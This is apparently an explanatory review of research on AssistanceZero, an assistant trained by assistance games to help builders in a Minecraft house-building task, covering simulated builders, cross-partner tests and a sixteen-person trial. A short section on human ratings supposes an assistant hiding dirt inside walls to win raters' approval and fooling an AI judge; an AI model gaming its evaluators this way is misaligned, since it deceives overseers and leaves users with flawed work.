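| Assistant | House completed | Builder's place and break actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 ± 3 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 ± 3 | 0.0% |
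| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 ± 3 | 2.2% |
| The same, rewarded only for its own actions | 74.0% | 200 ± 3 | 3.5% |
| The same, with the signal for choosing materials | 74.1% | 191 ± 3 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 ± 3 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero without search during the test | 80.2% | 158 ± 3 | 27.3% |

With AssistanceZero helping, more of the house got built and the builder took 21% fewer actions. The best version of PPO saved the builder less than 5% of its actions. With AssistanceZero, the share of the house that the builder built itself fell by a quarter, from about 71% to 53%, slightly more than its actions fell. The builder may have spent some of its remaining actions undoing the assistant's mistakes.

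AssistanceZero performed just as well with search turned off during the test, so extra computation per action doesn't explain its advantage over PPO. Search was still essential during training, because the policy head learned to imitate its output. AssistanceZero also trained for about 8.2 million steps, compared with 4.9 million for PPO, based on the settings in the appendix. More training might have helped PPO somewhat, but probably not enough to close such a large gap.

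These results are strong evidence that AssistanceZero can infer useful things about an unfamiliar house from a partner it has trained with. They are much weaker evidence about how it would do with people, because the same program was its partner in both training and testing.

### The case against training on human ratings

Companies usually train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare replies and training makes replies like the preferred ones more likely. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games avoid two problems with RLHF.

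People can approve of bad work. Suppose an assistant puts dirt inside a thick stone wall, where nobody will see it. A rater who looks at the house may give it full marks, and training on that rating would encourage the assistant to hide dirt in walls. In MBAG, the assistant loses a point for each block of dirt, whether or not anybody notices it, and gains nothing by looking helpful unless it brings the house closer to the plan.

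The other problem is that RLHF usually rewards single replies. Asking a question or acting cautiously may look less helpful than making a confident guess, even if it would lead to a better result later. An assistance game adds up the rewards over the whole session, so the assistant benefits from finding out what its partner wants. Laidlaw and colleagues also criticise assistants that work like autocomplete by predicting what the user would do next. If the person is about to finish a wall, the assistant may be more useful if it starts on the roof.

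The first argument is stronger. Raters could compare whole building sessions, as BASALT's judges did, and an assistant that held back when it was unsure would get credit for the result. But the raters would still miss the dirt in the wall. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train an MBAG assistant on human ratings, so there is no direct comparison showing how much worse one would be. This was partly because they thought standard RLHF was a poor fit for a two-player game.

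The assistance game's reward detects the dirt only because every house comes with an exact plan. A person who asks for a house in the style of the village has no such plan. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training a chatbot this way by using written task descriptions as the goals, with one language model playing the user and another judging whether the assistant completed the task. They expect less deception because the judge would know the task and be as capable as the assistant. That is plausible, but the assistant's reward would again depend on a judge it could fool.

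### Unfamiliar goals and unfamiliar partners

A trained assistant's performance is limited by the goals and the simulated partner it learned from. If its training contained only small houses, it may treat the first blocks of a bridge as the start of a wall. It should eventually change its predictions as evidence builds up, but by then it may have added several blocks that the person has to remove.

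Fern and colleagues calculated how many unwanted offers a wrong starting belief can cause in a simpler game, where unwanted help does no harm and the person accepts every useful offer. For one simple strategy, the number is at most −log₂ of the probability that the assistant first gave to the true goal. If that probability was 1/8, the assistant makes at most three unwanted offers, and if it was 1/1,024, at most ten. If it was zero, the formula gives no limit. Mistakes in MBAG do cause harm, so a bad starting belief is likely to do more damage there.

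The model also assumes that the goal stays the same throughout the game. If a person decides halfway through to add another floor, the assistant may treat the change as evidence that they had planned a taller house all along. This would be harmless if the person only adds blocks, but if they switch from wood to stone, the assistant might keep looking for a single plan that explains both the old walls and the new ones.

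The assistant learns what a builder's actions mean by watching a simulated partner, so its inferences depend on how that partner behaves. If the partner breaks only wrong blocks, the assistant will learn to treat every broken block as a correction. A person might break a block by accident or to get through a wall, and the assistant could then dismantle the rest of the row.

Research on chatbots shows that an assistant's training partner can affect how often people prefer it. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same assistant with different simulated users, then had 283 people compare them. People preferred a copy trained with a language model prompted to act like a user over the untrained assistant only 51% of the time, even though the copy's rewards had risen during training. The figure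 was 58% for a copy trained with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages.

The first of those results is a reason not to rely on the scores an assistant gets with its training partner, which Laidlaw and colleagues used to compare AssistanceZero with PPO. The second is more encouraging for MBAG, whose simulated builder also learned from recordings of people. But chatting and building are very different, so neither result helps much in estimating how large the gap would be in Minecraft.

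AssistanceZero can't yet be used for most of what people ask of an assistant. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) points out that AssistanceZero and earlier methods don't work when people express their goals in ordinary language. In the paper's method, a language model suggests several things the user might mean and judges how well each fits the conversation. The assistant asks a question only if it expects the answer to improve its work enough to outweigh the burden on the user.

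On a set of household planning tasks with simulated users, this method satisfied 56–59% of the users' preferences. A model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. By the method's estimate, asking first often had no benefit when users could easily correct a finished answer. MBAG's assistant can't ask questions, so it always has to act first and learn from corrections. This suits Minecraft, where a wrong block is usually easy to remove, better than tasks where mistakes are hard to undo.

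## How closely did the simulated builders resemble people?

AssistanceZero needed far more practice than people could reasonably have given it, so it trained with a program instead of a person. If that program always finishes the walls before starting the roof, the assistant may learn to rely on that order and misread a person who starts with the roof.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight programs for simulating human builders. The one they chose built houses at about the same pace as people and predicted their individual actions fairly well. But it was based on recordings of only five people, and it planned ahead without considering what the assistant might do.

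### A warning from a cooking game

Much of the worry about simulated partners comes from *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), by Carroll, Shah and colleagues. They built a simple version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it for 20 points. They easily get in each other's way, so a good cook has to anticipate what the other will do.

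The researchers trained some agents by self-play, where an agent practises with copies of itself, and others in a population of varied agents. A third kind practised with a behaviour clone, a program trained to imitate people. For each of five kitchens, the researchers had about 16 recordings of two people playing together, which they split in half. They used one half to train the practice partner and the other to train a separate clone for the tests, so that no agent was tested with the clone it had practised with.

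The self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves and far worse with the test clone. In one kitchen they had learned to use only the top pot, so when their partner started filling the bottom pot, they stood waiting for soup from the top one. The agent that had practised with a clone used both pots and scored much higher.

Carroll and colleagues then had 60 people play, each with one kind of agent. The agent trained with a clone beat the others in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the remaining two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant, but smaller than in simulation. The researchers guess that people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits. In a cramped kitchen, for example, they learned to step aside for an agent that would take only one route to the serving counter. The clone couldn't adapt in this way, so the simulation probably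 understated how well the self-play agents worked with people.

Even a slightly wrong model of the partner can make an agent perform much worse. Carroll and colleagues also tested an agent that used a clone's predictions to plan. It did well when paired with that exact clone, but got stuck in loops with a clone trained on the other half of the recordings. The agents that learned by trial and error handled the same mismatch much better.

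This is good evidence that a rough copy of human play makes a better training partner than another AI agent does, but it doesn't show how accurate the copy has to be. Human play is also easier to copy in Overcooked than in MBAG, because each cook has six possible actions and both know the goal.

### Eighteen recordings

For MBAG, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 sessions in which five people built houses. Four of the five had played Minecraft before. In nine sessions, the person built alone and was told to work quickly and efficiently. In the other nine, an experienced Minecraft player helped without seeing the plan. The two players could watch each other's actions but had no other way to communicate.

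The same expert was the helper in all nine sessions. The recordings therefore show how people respond to a competent human helper, who probably rarely built walls too high or filled in doorways. They contain no examples of people dealing with AssistanceZero's mistakes, so a simulated builder trained on the recordings has to extrapolate how a person would react to such mistakes.

### Three kinds of simulated builder

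The researchers trained two of the eight builders without the recordings, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero. Both learned to build houses from a blueprint they could see and were rewarded for correct blocks. The PPO builder also got a bonus for keeping its choices varied, which approximates a common model of human behaviour in which people usually choose good actions but sometimes choose worse ones. The AlphaZero builder lost 0.2 points for each step it did nothing. This probably made it less like people, who stop to look at the blueprint.

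Three more builders used behaviour cloning. One learned from the solo sessions, one from the sessions with a helper and one from all 18. A network can easily memorise particular houses from so few recordings, so the researchers randomly swapped the block types during training. A stone house with a wooden roof might become a wooden house with a stone roof. They also gave the network a memory of the session so far, which improved its predictions. The memory may also let one program represent several people, because it can make different predictions for a fast builder and a slow one.

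The last three builders used piKL, which combines a clone with the same kind of tree search that AssistanceZero uses. Unlike AssistanceZero, piKL is given the plan, so it can calculate which blocks would earn a point. The clone supplies P, the starting probability of each action in the search formula. Raising the constant c makes the builder follow the clone, and therefore the human recordings, more closely and gives less weight to reward.

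Suppose the clone gives a useful action a 10% chance and a useless one 90%, and the search values them at 1 and 0. In 100 tries, the search picks the useful action about 32 times if c is 10, 13 times if c is 30 and 11 times if c is 50. Laidlaw and colleagues chose 30, so in a case like this planning would change the clone's choices only slightly. Over a few hundred actions, such small changes can greatly affect how much of the house gets built.

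### Predicting actions and matching pace

The researchers used cross entropy to measure how well each builder predicted people's actions. For each action a person took, they calculated the same negative-logarithm loss that trains AssistanceZero's human action head, then averaged the losses. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 0. If a builder gave one of the person's actions a probability of 50% and the next 5%, its losses would be 0.69 and 3.00, for an average of 1.84.

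They tested the clones and the piKL builders by cross-validation, which means training on some recordings and testing on others. They also had each builder construct 1,000 houses alone and compared its progress with that of the human participants:

| Simulated builder | Cross entropy, person alone | Cross entropy, person with helper | House finished after 5 min | After 10 min | After 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
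| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Clone, solo sessions | 2.11 | 2.15 | 13% | 30% | 58% |
| Clone, sessions with helper | 2.13 | 2.06 | 18% | 40% | 71% |
| Clone, all sessions | 1.89 | 1.99 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| piKL, solo sessions | 2.18 | 2.37 | 40% | 66% | 82% |
| piKL, sessions with helper | 2.25 | 2.29 | 42% | 74% | 92% |
| piKL, all sessions | 1.98 | 2.20 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
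| People | – | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

The two reward-maximising builders, AlphaZero and PPO, behaved very differently from people. After five minutes, AlphaZero had finished 97% of a house, while people had finished 42%. PPO's cross entropy of 12.23 corresponds to giving the person's action a probability of about one in 200,000. Giving each of MBAG's roughly 20,000 actions the same probability would have scored about 10, so PPO predicted people's actions worse than uniform guessing. It must often have given a very high probability to a different action from the one the person took.

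The clone trained on all the sessions predicted people's actions best, typically giving the person's next action a probability of around 15%. That is respectable, since there may be dozens of sensible places for the next block. But this clone built much more slowly than people. After five minutes it had finished only 17% of a house, while the piKL version had finished 44%, slightly more than people had.

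A clone can predict well and still build badly. Cross entropy measures its predictions one action at a time, always from a situation that a person reached, but a clone building a house by itself has to continue from its own mistakes. A misplaced block can create a situation unlike any in the recordings, which makes the next action more likely to be wrong too. Laidlaw and colleagues think these accumulating errors explain the clones' slow progress.

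Their tests of the clone's components also show that it can improve on one measure while getting worse on the other. When they stopped giving the clone its previous action as input, it became worse at predicting people's actions, and its cross entropy on solo sessions rose from 1.89 to 2.40. But it finished 22% of a house in five minutes instead of 17%, which is slightly closer to the human pace.

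### How much the match in pace proves

Laidlaw and colleagues chose the piKL builder trained on all the sessions as a compromise between the two measures. They chose its value of c in the same way:

| Value of c | Cross entropy, person alone | Cross entropy, person with helper | After 5 min | After 10 min | After 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.28 | 2.61 | 60% | 82% | 92% |
| 30 | 1.98 | 2.20 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
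| 50 | 1.91 | 2.08 | 36% | 65% | 88% |
| People | – | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

The builder was too fast early on with c at 10 and too slow with c at 50. The researchers picked 30 partly because it matched people's pace, so the match is not independent evidence that piKL resembles people. A stronger test would have set c using data from some participants and then compared the builder's pace with the other participants' pace.

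The human figures are also uncertain. If they come from the solo sessions, they are averages over nine houses, and one unusually slow participant could shift them by several percentage points. The differences between the builder and people are too small to mean much, but those between people and either AlphaZero or the clones are far too large to be explained by who took part.

Neither measure directly tests the behaviour that an assistant most relies on. The assistant infers the plan from the order in which its partner works and the blocks its partner breaks. A simulated builder could finish 44% of a house in five minutes and still repair the assistant's mistakes much sooner than a person would. An assistant trained with it might take a person's delay as a sign that the misplaced block was right. Comparing how long people and simulated builders leave a wrong block standing would help check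 for this difference.

### Swapping training partners

Laidlaw and colleagues also trained an AssistanceZero assistant with each of the eight builders, then tested every assistant with all eight. Each pair built 100 houses. An assistant that has learned only the habits of the builder it trained with should do well with that builder and badly with the others.

In most pairings, the assistant saved its partner some work without reducing how much of the house got built. Assistants trained with piKL builders did best overall on both measures, the amount of the house built and the number of actions the partner took. Those trained with PPO and AlphaZero builders did worst. They had probably seen few of the detours and mistakes that the other builders made. Their training partners also finished most of a house within three minutes, which left the assistants little time to learn how to help.

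These tests favour assistants trained on human data, because six of the eight test partners came from the same 18 recordings. An assistant trained with one of those six has already practised with a partner much like the other five. The researchers also did not test with people the assistants trained with the other seven builders, so the human study can show whether the piKL-trained assistant helped, but not whether it helped more than an assistant trained with, say, the plain clone would have.

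Chatbot research provides some evidence that swapping partners is a good way to predict what people will prefer. Suh and colleagues ran similar cross-tests with simulated chatbot users. The assistant trained with a simulator that had learned from real messages scored highest with all five simulated users, including one that was based on separate conversations and had not been used to train any assistant. With that user, the assistant scored 82.8 out of 100, and the runner-up scored 76.8. Assistants trained with language models playing a user came close to the top assistant only when the test partner was also a language model playing a user. When people compared the assistants, they preferred the one that had done best in the cross-tests.

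### A builder that doesn't expect help

When the piKL builder plans, it assumes that the other player will do nothing. Suppose two walls are missing and the assistant has started on the north one. A person who trusts the assistant will build the south wall, but the builder plans as if the north wall will stay as it is unless the builder works on it. The builder does see each block once the assistant has placed it, so it won't try to place the same block again.

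For the same reason, the search gives the builder no incentive to teach the assistant, test it or wait for it. A person might place one corner of the roof early as a hint, break a block to see whether the assistant understands, or stand back while it finishes a row. These actions help only if the other player responds, which never happens in the search. The clone inside piKL may still imitate some of this behaviour, since half of its recordings include a helper, but the planning makes such behaviour less likely.

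The cross entropy figures fit this explanation. For all three piKL builders, adding planning to the clone raised cross entropy by 0.07 to 0.12 on solo sessions, but by 0.21 to 0.23 on sessions with a helper. Planning made the builders a worse match for people mainly when somebody was helping, which is the situation an assistant trains in. Other explanations are possible. For example, people may be harder to plan for when they have a helper.

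People act differently when they want someone to learn from their actions. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, had 60 people move through a grid with three possible goals. Some only had to reach the goal. Others earned a bonus if a partner could work out the goal's location from their moves. On average, the second group took the more revealing route in 1.82 of three attempts, compared with 1.05 for the first group. In a second experiment, some coloured tiles were safe and others cost points. People showing the task to someone else walked across several safe colours, and sometimes went back and forth between them, when a direct route would have been quicker.

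MBAG players probably teach less than this, because they have a house to finish and could place each hint block somewhere more convenient. But participants who realise that the assistant learns from what they do might start giving it hints, and the assistant gets little practice with hints from the chosen builder.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) compares two mistakes a robot can make about a person: treating someone who is teaching as if they were just doing the task, and reading hints into the actions of someone who isn't teaching. The paper proves that the second mistake always leads to worse performance in the games it considers. By that argument, training with a builder that never teaches is the safer mistake.

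Lazarski and Fisac reply that a robot that expects hints responds more strongly to what people do, which gives people more control over it even if the assumption is wrong. Their evidence consists of proofs and computed examples, with no human participants. For now, there is more reason to worry about the builder's failure to wait for the assistant or divide up the work, because neither argument covers these problems.

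### Simulated users in other studies

Recent comparisons outside Minecraft suggest that simulated users are better at ranking assistants than at predicting how well they will do. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested one customer-service agent with 451 people and with 31 language models playing the customer. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people, but up to 77.8% with a simulated customer. The simulated customers were more polite, gave more information at the start and complained less when things went wrong. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), which included participants from four countries, found that tests with simulated users overestimated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks but underestimated it on hard ones. *SimulatorArena* (2025) had more encouraging results. The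 best simulators were given profiles of real users' backgrounds and writing styles, and the simulators' ratings of assistants had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with people's.

Zhou and colleagues also found that more capable language models were not reliably better at imitating customers, much as AlphaZero was an excellent builder but imitated people poorly. When they prompted one model to behave more like the people in their study, some of its habits became more human, but its overall resemblance score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Similarly, making the clone build at a human pace made it worse at predicting human actions.

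All these simulated users had to hold a conversation, whereas the MBAG builder only has to place and break blocks. *MindZero* is a closer comparison because its helper also infers somebody's goal from their actions. In household tasks, the helper sped up a simulated partner by 19.1% and twelve real people by 19.7%. The agreement is encouraging, but the human figure has a standard error of 6.3 percentage points, so the true speedup for people could plausibly be from about 7% to 32%.

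## What happened when real people built with the assistant?

The first published results for AssistanceZero came from simulated builders. *Scalably Solving Assistance Games* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) reported that it was better than assistants trained by imitation or ordinary trial and error at helping them build unfamiliar houses. The full paper, presented at a machine learning conference in 2025, added a live trial with sixteen people. Participants needed fewer actions to build a house with AssistanceZero than alone. They found it much more helpful than an assistant trained to imitate an expert player, but less helpful than a human expert.

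### What the simulation predicted

Before turning to people, Laidlaw and colleagues tested their assistants with the piKL builder, the program they had chosen as the best stand-in for a human player. They report averages over 1,000 games for each assistant, using houses from the test set:

| Assistant | House completed | Builder's place and break actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
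| None | 90.0% ± 0.8 | 245 ± 4 | – |
| Pretrained | 89.8% ± 0.7 | 240 ± 4 | 2.3% ± 0.5 |
| SFT | 90.4% ± 0.7 | 241 ± 4 | 2.9% ± 0.3 |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% ± 2.4 | 179 ± 11 | 26.0% ± 3.3 |

The pretrained and SFT assistants, which both learned by imitation, barely helped the simulated builder. The SFT assistant saved it 4 actions out of 245, which is within the margin of error. AssistanceZero saved it 66 actions, or 27%, and built about a quarter of the house.

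These numbers can't be combined with those from the test against PPO, because the builder in that test was a plain clone of human players. The clone finished about 71% of a house when it worked alone, while the piKL builder finished 90%.

AssistanceZero's margins of error are about three times as wide as the other assistants'. In the test against PPO, where every assistant played 1,000 games, its margins were similar to the others'. The wider margins would fit an average over roughly 100 games, so the researchers may have run fewer games with AssistanceZero than they reported. The conclusion doesn't depend on this, since the saving is about six times the margin of error.

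The 27% figure is probably too optimistic as a prediction for people, because AssistanceZero had trained with this same builder, whereas a person would be a new partner. The tests in which Laidlaw and colleagues varied the assistant's partner are a better guide. The same assistant reduced the builder's actions by about 10% to 27% with the six builders that had learned from human recordings. With the plain clone of all the sessions, for example, they fell from 200 to 159. The results were more extreme with the two builders that had learned without human recordings. The AlphaZero builder's actions fell by 32%, but the PPO builder's rose by 16%, from 389 to 450.

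A reasonable forecast for people would therefore have been a saving of between 10% and 27%, with some chance of no saving.

### An assistant that imitates an expert

Companies usually build a chatbot in stages. During pretraining, a network learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to imitate good replies written by people, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains it further on people's judgements of its replies. Laidlaw and colleagues reproduced pretraining and SFT in Minecraft.

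For pretraining, they had the plain clone build houses in 10,000 games. They deleted the plans from the game records and trained a network to predict the builder's next action without them. To do this well, the network has to learn what houses usually look like.

The pretrained assistant does what the network predicts its partner will do next, much as a code-completion tool finishes a programmer's line. To make it act mainly when the network gave an action a high probability, the researchers used a temperature of 0.3, which raises each action's probability to the power 1/0.3 and rescales the results to add up to 1.

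Suppose the network gives a 20% chance to doing nothing and a 10% chance to each of eight possible blocks. The adjustment lowers the assistant's chance of placing a block from 80% to 44%. If the network had instead given the 80% to a single block, the adjustment would raise that chance to 99%. The assistant therefore places blocks less often when its partner might do many different things, and more often when one of them is much more likely than the rest.

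To make the SFT assistant, the researchers trained the pretrained network further to imitate the expert player who had helped in nine recorded sessions. They tested 540 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the recordings, for 100 games each with the plain clone. They then retested the best 20 for 1,000 games each and kept the one whose assistant built the largest share of the house. With those settings, they discarded the part of the pretrained network that chose actions and trained it again from scratch on the expert's play. This makes sense because a good helper often does something different from what its partner is about to do.

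Careless tuning is therefore unlikely to explain the SFT assistant's poor results. The nine recordings it was trained on are a more likely cause. They show where the expert placed each block but not why, and nine sessions are very few for learning how an expert guesses the shape of a roof. An SFT assistant trained on hundreds of sessions might have performed much better.

The comparison was fairly even in terms of human data, though, because AssistanceZero's simulated builder came from the same 18 sessions. AssistanceZero's main advantage was that it then practised with that builder for millions of steps and learned from the results.

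Laidlaw and colleagues did not go on to RLHF. They had doubts about asking people to judge single actions, and they argue that chatbots trained with SFT alone often perform nearly as well as those trained with RLHF. That argument is weak here because an assistant that builds only 3% of a house has a lot of room to improve. The trial compares AssistanceZero with an imitator, so it doesn't show whether AssistanceZero would beat an assistant trained on human ratings.

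### Sixteen people, sixteen houses

The sixteen participants were aged 18 to 39, and each received a $20 gift card. They answered questions about their experience with Minecraft and other video games, then read a guide to the controls.

MBAG usually uses its own simulator, which runs about 100 times as fast as Minecraft. For the trial, the researchers connected the simulator to the real game with a modified version of Malmo, Microsoft's software for linking AI programs to Minecraft. The software detected what the participant did in the game and passed it to the simulator, then carried out the assistant's actions in the game.

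Participants could display the whole plan as see-through blocks, display only the blocks they could place at that moment, or hide the plan. None of the assistants, including the human expert, could see the plan.

Each participant built the same house five times. The first build was for practice, and the participant did it alone. The other four were:

- alone
- with the SFT assistant
- with AssistanceZero
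- with the expert human player

Each participant built a different house from the test set. If they had all built the same one, the expert would have known the plan after helping the first participant or two. Using sixteen houses also makes it less likely that the results depend on one design that happened to suit AssistanceZero.

People get better at building a house when they repeat it. If everyone had built alone first and with the assistants later, some of the improvement from practice would have looked like help from the assistants. To account for this, the researchers used a Latin square, a set of orders in which each condition appears equally often in each position. For example, one order might be alone, SFT, AssistanceZero, expert. Moving the first condition to the end gives SFT, AssistanceZero, expert, alone, and doing this twice more completes the set of four. The researchers made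 four such sets from random starting orders, which gave sixteen orders, one for each participant.

This method balances the effect of practice, but it doesn't fully balance the effect of the previous partner. In the example, AssistanceZero comes right after the SFT assistant in three of the four orders. Someone who has just worked with a useless helper may be more generous to the next one. Starting from four different orders should reduce this problem but probably won't remove it.

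Practice may also have reduced how much any assistant could help. Participants had already built the house at least once before working with an assistant, so they knew roughly where everything went. A first-time builder would probably make more mistakes and stop more often to check the plan, giving an assistant more time to contribute.

The trial was single-blind. Participants knew nothing about the assistant they were working with, and the researchers did not tell them whether the three assistants differed. This should have limited bias towards the human or against a machine, although some participants may have recognised the human from how the character moved.

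The expert knew which condition it was. The paper's acknowledgements name him as Micah Carroll, the first author of the Overcooked study of how AI agents coordinate with people. He was an experienced Minecraft player from the researchers' university, but not an author of the Minecraft paper. An expert who has studied coordination may well be a better partner than most good Minecraft players.

### How helpful people found the assistants

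After each build with an assistant, the participant rated its overall helpfulness from 1 to 5:

| Assistant | Average rating | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1.7 | 1.4 to 2.0 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 | 2.7 to 3.5 |
| Expert human | 4.0 | 3.5 to 4.5 |

Sixteen people are enough to show that AssistanceZero was more helpful than the SFT assistant. Their average scores differ by 1.4 points, with a margin of error of √(0.4² + 0.3²), or 0.5 points, if the errors in the two averages are independent.

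The gap between AssistanceZero and the expert is less certain. It is 0.9 points with a margin of about 0.6, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.5 points. These margins are rough because the same people rated all three assistants. The differences between each participant's ratings would give more exact margins.

Laidlaw and colleagues call AssistanceZero "nearly as helpful" as the expert in the caption of their main results chart, but mention a "sizeable gap" between the two in their discussion of the trial. The second description is more accurate, because AssistanceZero's rating is about 60% of the way from the SFT assistant's to the expert's, and only just above the middle of the scale.

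The expert's rating is an unreliable benchmark, however. The same expert helped all sixteen participants, so the confidence interval reflects differences among participants, not among experts. A different expert might have averaged 3.5 or 4.5. Participants also seem to have disagreed about the expert more than about either program. With sixteen people, the expert's interval of ±0.5 implies a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, compared with 0.9 for AssistanceZero and 0.7 for the SFT assistant. Some participants must have given the expert a 3 or lower.

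The rule against talking probably limited the expert more than it limited the programs, which couldn't use language. A human helper would normally ask how high the walls should be, and one answer could replace several minutes of guessing. The expert would presumably have scored higher if allowed to talk, so the trial probably understates the gap between AssistanceZero and a human helper.

Participants also rated their own performance and their agreement with eight statements about each assistant, on a scale from strongly disagree to strongly agree. One statement was that they had wanted the assistant to be more active in placing and breaking blocks, and another was that they had wanted it to be less active. These answers help explain a low rating, since an assistant may be unhelpful because it does too little or because it keeps interfering. The other six were that the participant could predict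 what the assistant would do, that the assistant understood their intentions, could predict the house well, learned from its mistakes and was helpful overall, and that the participant preferred building with it to building alone.

Preferring to build with the assistant is a stricter test than finding it helpful. Many people could still prefer to build without an assistant whose average rating is 3.1. Laidlaw and colleagues chart the average answers to all these questions but give numbers only for overall helpfulness.

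The paper also summarises the written comments. Participants were impressed by how well AssistanceZero learned from corrections. After they broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would break several more. They wrote that the SFT assistant was not helpful at all. The summary doesn't say how many people made each comment, so it is better evidence of what stood out to participants than of how widely they agreed.

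### How many actions the assistant saved

The researchers counted each participant's place and break actions when building with an assistant, then divided that count by the number the participant needed alone. For example, a participant who needed 240 actions alone and 180 with the assistant would have a ratio of 0.75, a saving of 25%. The ratio allows comparison between large and small houses. The assistant's mistakes raise it, because each block the participant has to remove adds to the count.

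With AssistanceZero, participants took significantly fewer actions than they did alone (p < 0.05 in a one-sided t-test). If the assistant made no difference on average, a reduction at least this large would appear by chance less than 5% of the time.

Laidlaw and colleagues show the size of the reduction only in a box plot and give no average. The plot's scale is marked from 40% fewer actions to 20% more, so even the expert's help probably didn't cut anyone's actions by much more than 40%. The 27% reduction in simulation is well inside this range.

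The test result also implies a minimum average saving. With sixteen participants, the average must exceed 1.753 standard errors to pass a one-sided test at this level. The standard error is the standard deviation of the participants' individual savings divided by 4, the square root of the number of participants. If the standard deviation was 15 percentage points, for example, the average saving must have been at least 6.6%.

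A two-sided test, which allows for the possibility that the assistant makes things worse, would have been more cautious and would have required 8.0%. Laidlaw and colleagues had good reason to expect a saving, but some of their PPO assistants had added to the simulated builder's work, and so had AssistanceZero itself when paired with the PPO builder. They report only that p was below 0.05, so it is unclear whether the result would pass a two-sided test.

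Each participant's solo build affects the results for all three assistants. Someone who needed 180 actions with AssistanceZero would have saved 25% if their solo build took 240 actions, but only 10% if it took 200. A participant who misclicked a lot while building alone would make every assistant look better. Having each person build alone twice would have reduced this noise, but it would have made the sessions longer and given participants even more practice.

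A more serious limitation is that the count leaves out movement and time. Participants could reduce their actions by standing back and letting the assistant work. Suppose somebody builds a house alone in 12 minutes with 240 actions, then takes 15 minutes and 180 actions with the assistant. The researchers' measure would show a 25% reduction, but a person in a hurry would rather have worked alone. The count also leaves out the effort of watching the assistant and checking its work against the plan.

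The ratings partly make up for this, since participants who waited a long time would probably have given lower ratings. Still, the average time for each condition would have been useful, especially because the simulated results also leave out time.

### A foundation, a roof and a wall

Laidlaw and colleagues published three short clips of AssistanceZero. In one, a person digs the outline of a foundation. The assistant starts breaking the blocks inside the outline, and the two of them finish the hole together. This help requires very little information about the house but can save a lot of work. If the foundation is seven blocks by six, the outline contains 22 blocks and the inside 20, so a person who digs only the outline avoids nearly half the digging.

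In another clip, the person places only the first few blocks of a roof, and the assistant works out how it should continue. The person then leaves to build another part of the house while the assistant completes the roof. An assistant that only predicted its partner's next action would have had less reason to finish the roof after the person moved on.

The piKL builder plans as if it were building alone, so it has no reason to leave the roof to its partner. If many participants divided the work like this, they may have benefited more from the assistant than the simulated builder did.

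The last clip shows the assistant helping to fix stone walls that it built one block too high. The network can recognise the person's first broken block as a correction because its input includes which player last placed or broke a block at each location. It can therefore detect that the person removed a block the assistant had placed.

A rough calculation shows why participants might value this behaviour even though it begins with a mistake. One extra layer of wall around a hut five blocks square is 16 blocks. If the person breaks one block and the assistant understands the correction, it breaks the other 15, which the person would otherwise have to break. The assistant wastes 31 actions, 16 building the layer and 15 removing blocks, but this matters little to the person as long as the assistant had nothing more useful to do.

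The researchers chose these clips to illustrate helpful behaviour, so the clips don't show how often it happens. They also published complete recordings of two participants in all four conditions, which show how the assistant behaves the rest of the time, though only with two people and two houses.

### How the forecast compares with the trial

Set side by side, the simulated and live results agree wherever both are available:

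| | Simulated builder | Sixteen people |
|---|---|---|
| Actions with AssistanceZero, compared with building alone | 27% fewer | Significantly fewer |
| More helpful AI assistant | AssistanceZero, by saved actions and share built | AssistanceZero, by ratings |
| SFT assistant | Saved less than 2% of actions | Rated 1.7 out of 5 |
| Expert human helper | No equivalent test | Rated 0.9 points above AssistanceZero |
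| Learning from corrections | Not measured separately | Praised in written comments |

The simulation ranked the two AI assistants correctly, but this was an easy test. A random guess would have been right half the time, and the simulated gap between the two was very large. The researchers did not test the pretrained assistant or any of the PPO assistants with people. A harder test would have included assistants with similar simulated scores, because researchers most need to know whether they can trust a simulation when the scores are close.

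It is less clear whether the simulation predicted the right amount of help. Besides the missing average, the tasks differed slightly, because the simulated builder left about a tenth of the house unfinished when it worked alone, while the participants completed it. If the builder had finished each house at the same number of actions per percentage point, it would have needed about 272 actions alone and 193 with AssistanceZero, a saving of 29%. But the last blocks are often decorations, which the assistant can't easily guess, so the saving on a complete house would probably be a little smaller.

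People may also adapt to an assistant in ways that the simulated builder can't, such as learning to leave the roof to it or to correct a mistake before it spreads. This would increase the saving, while having practised building the house would probably reduce it. The trial can't separate these effects, so even an average saving of exactly 27% with real people would not prove that the simulated builder behaved like a person.

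The live trial's clearest additions to the simulated results are the comparison with a human helper and the participants' opinions. Participants rated AssistanceZero in the middle of the scale, well below a silent human expert. From the simulated results alone, a reader might have concluded that it was already a very good assistant, since it did a quarter of the building without seeing the plan.

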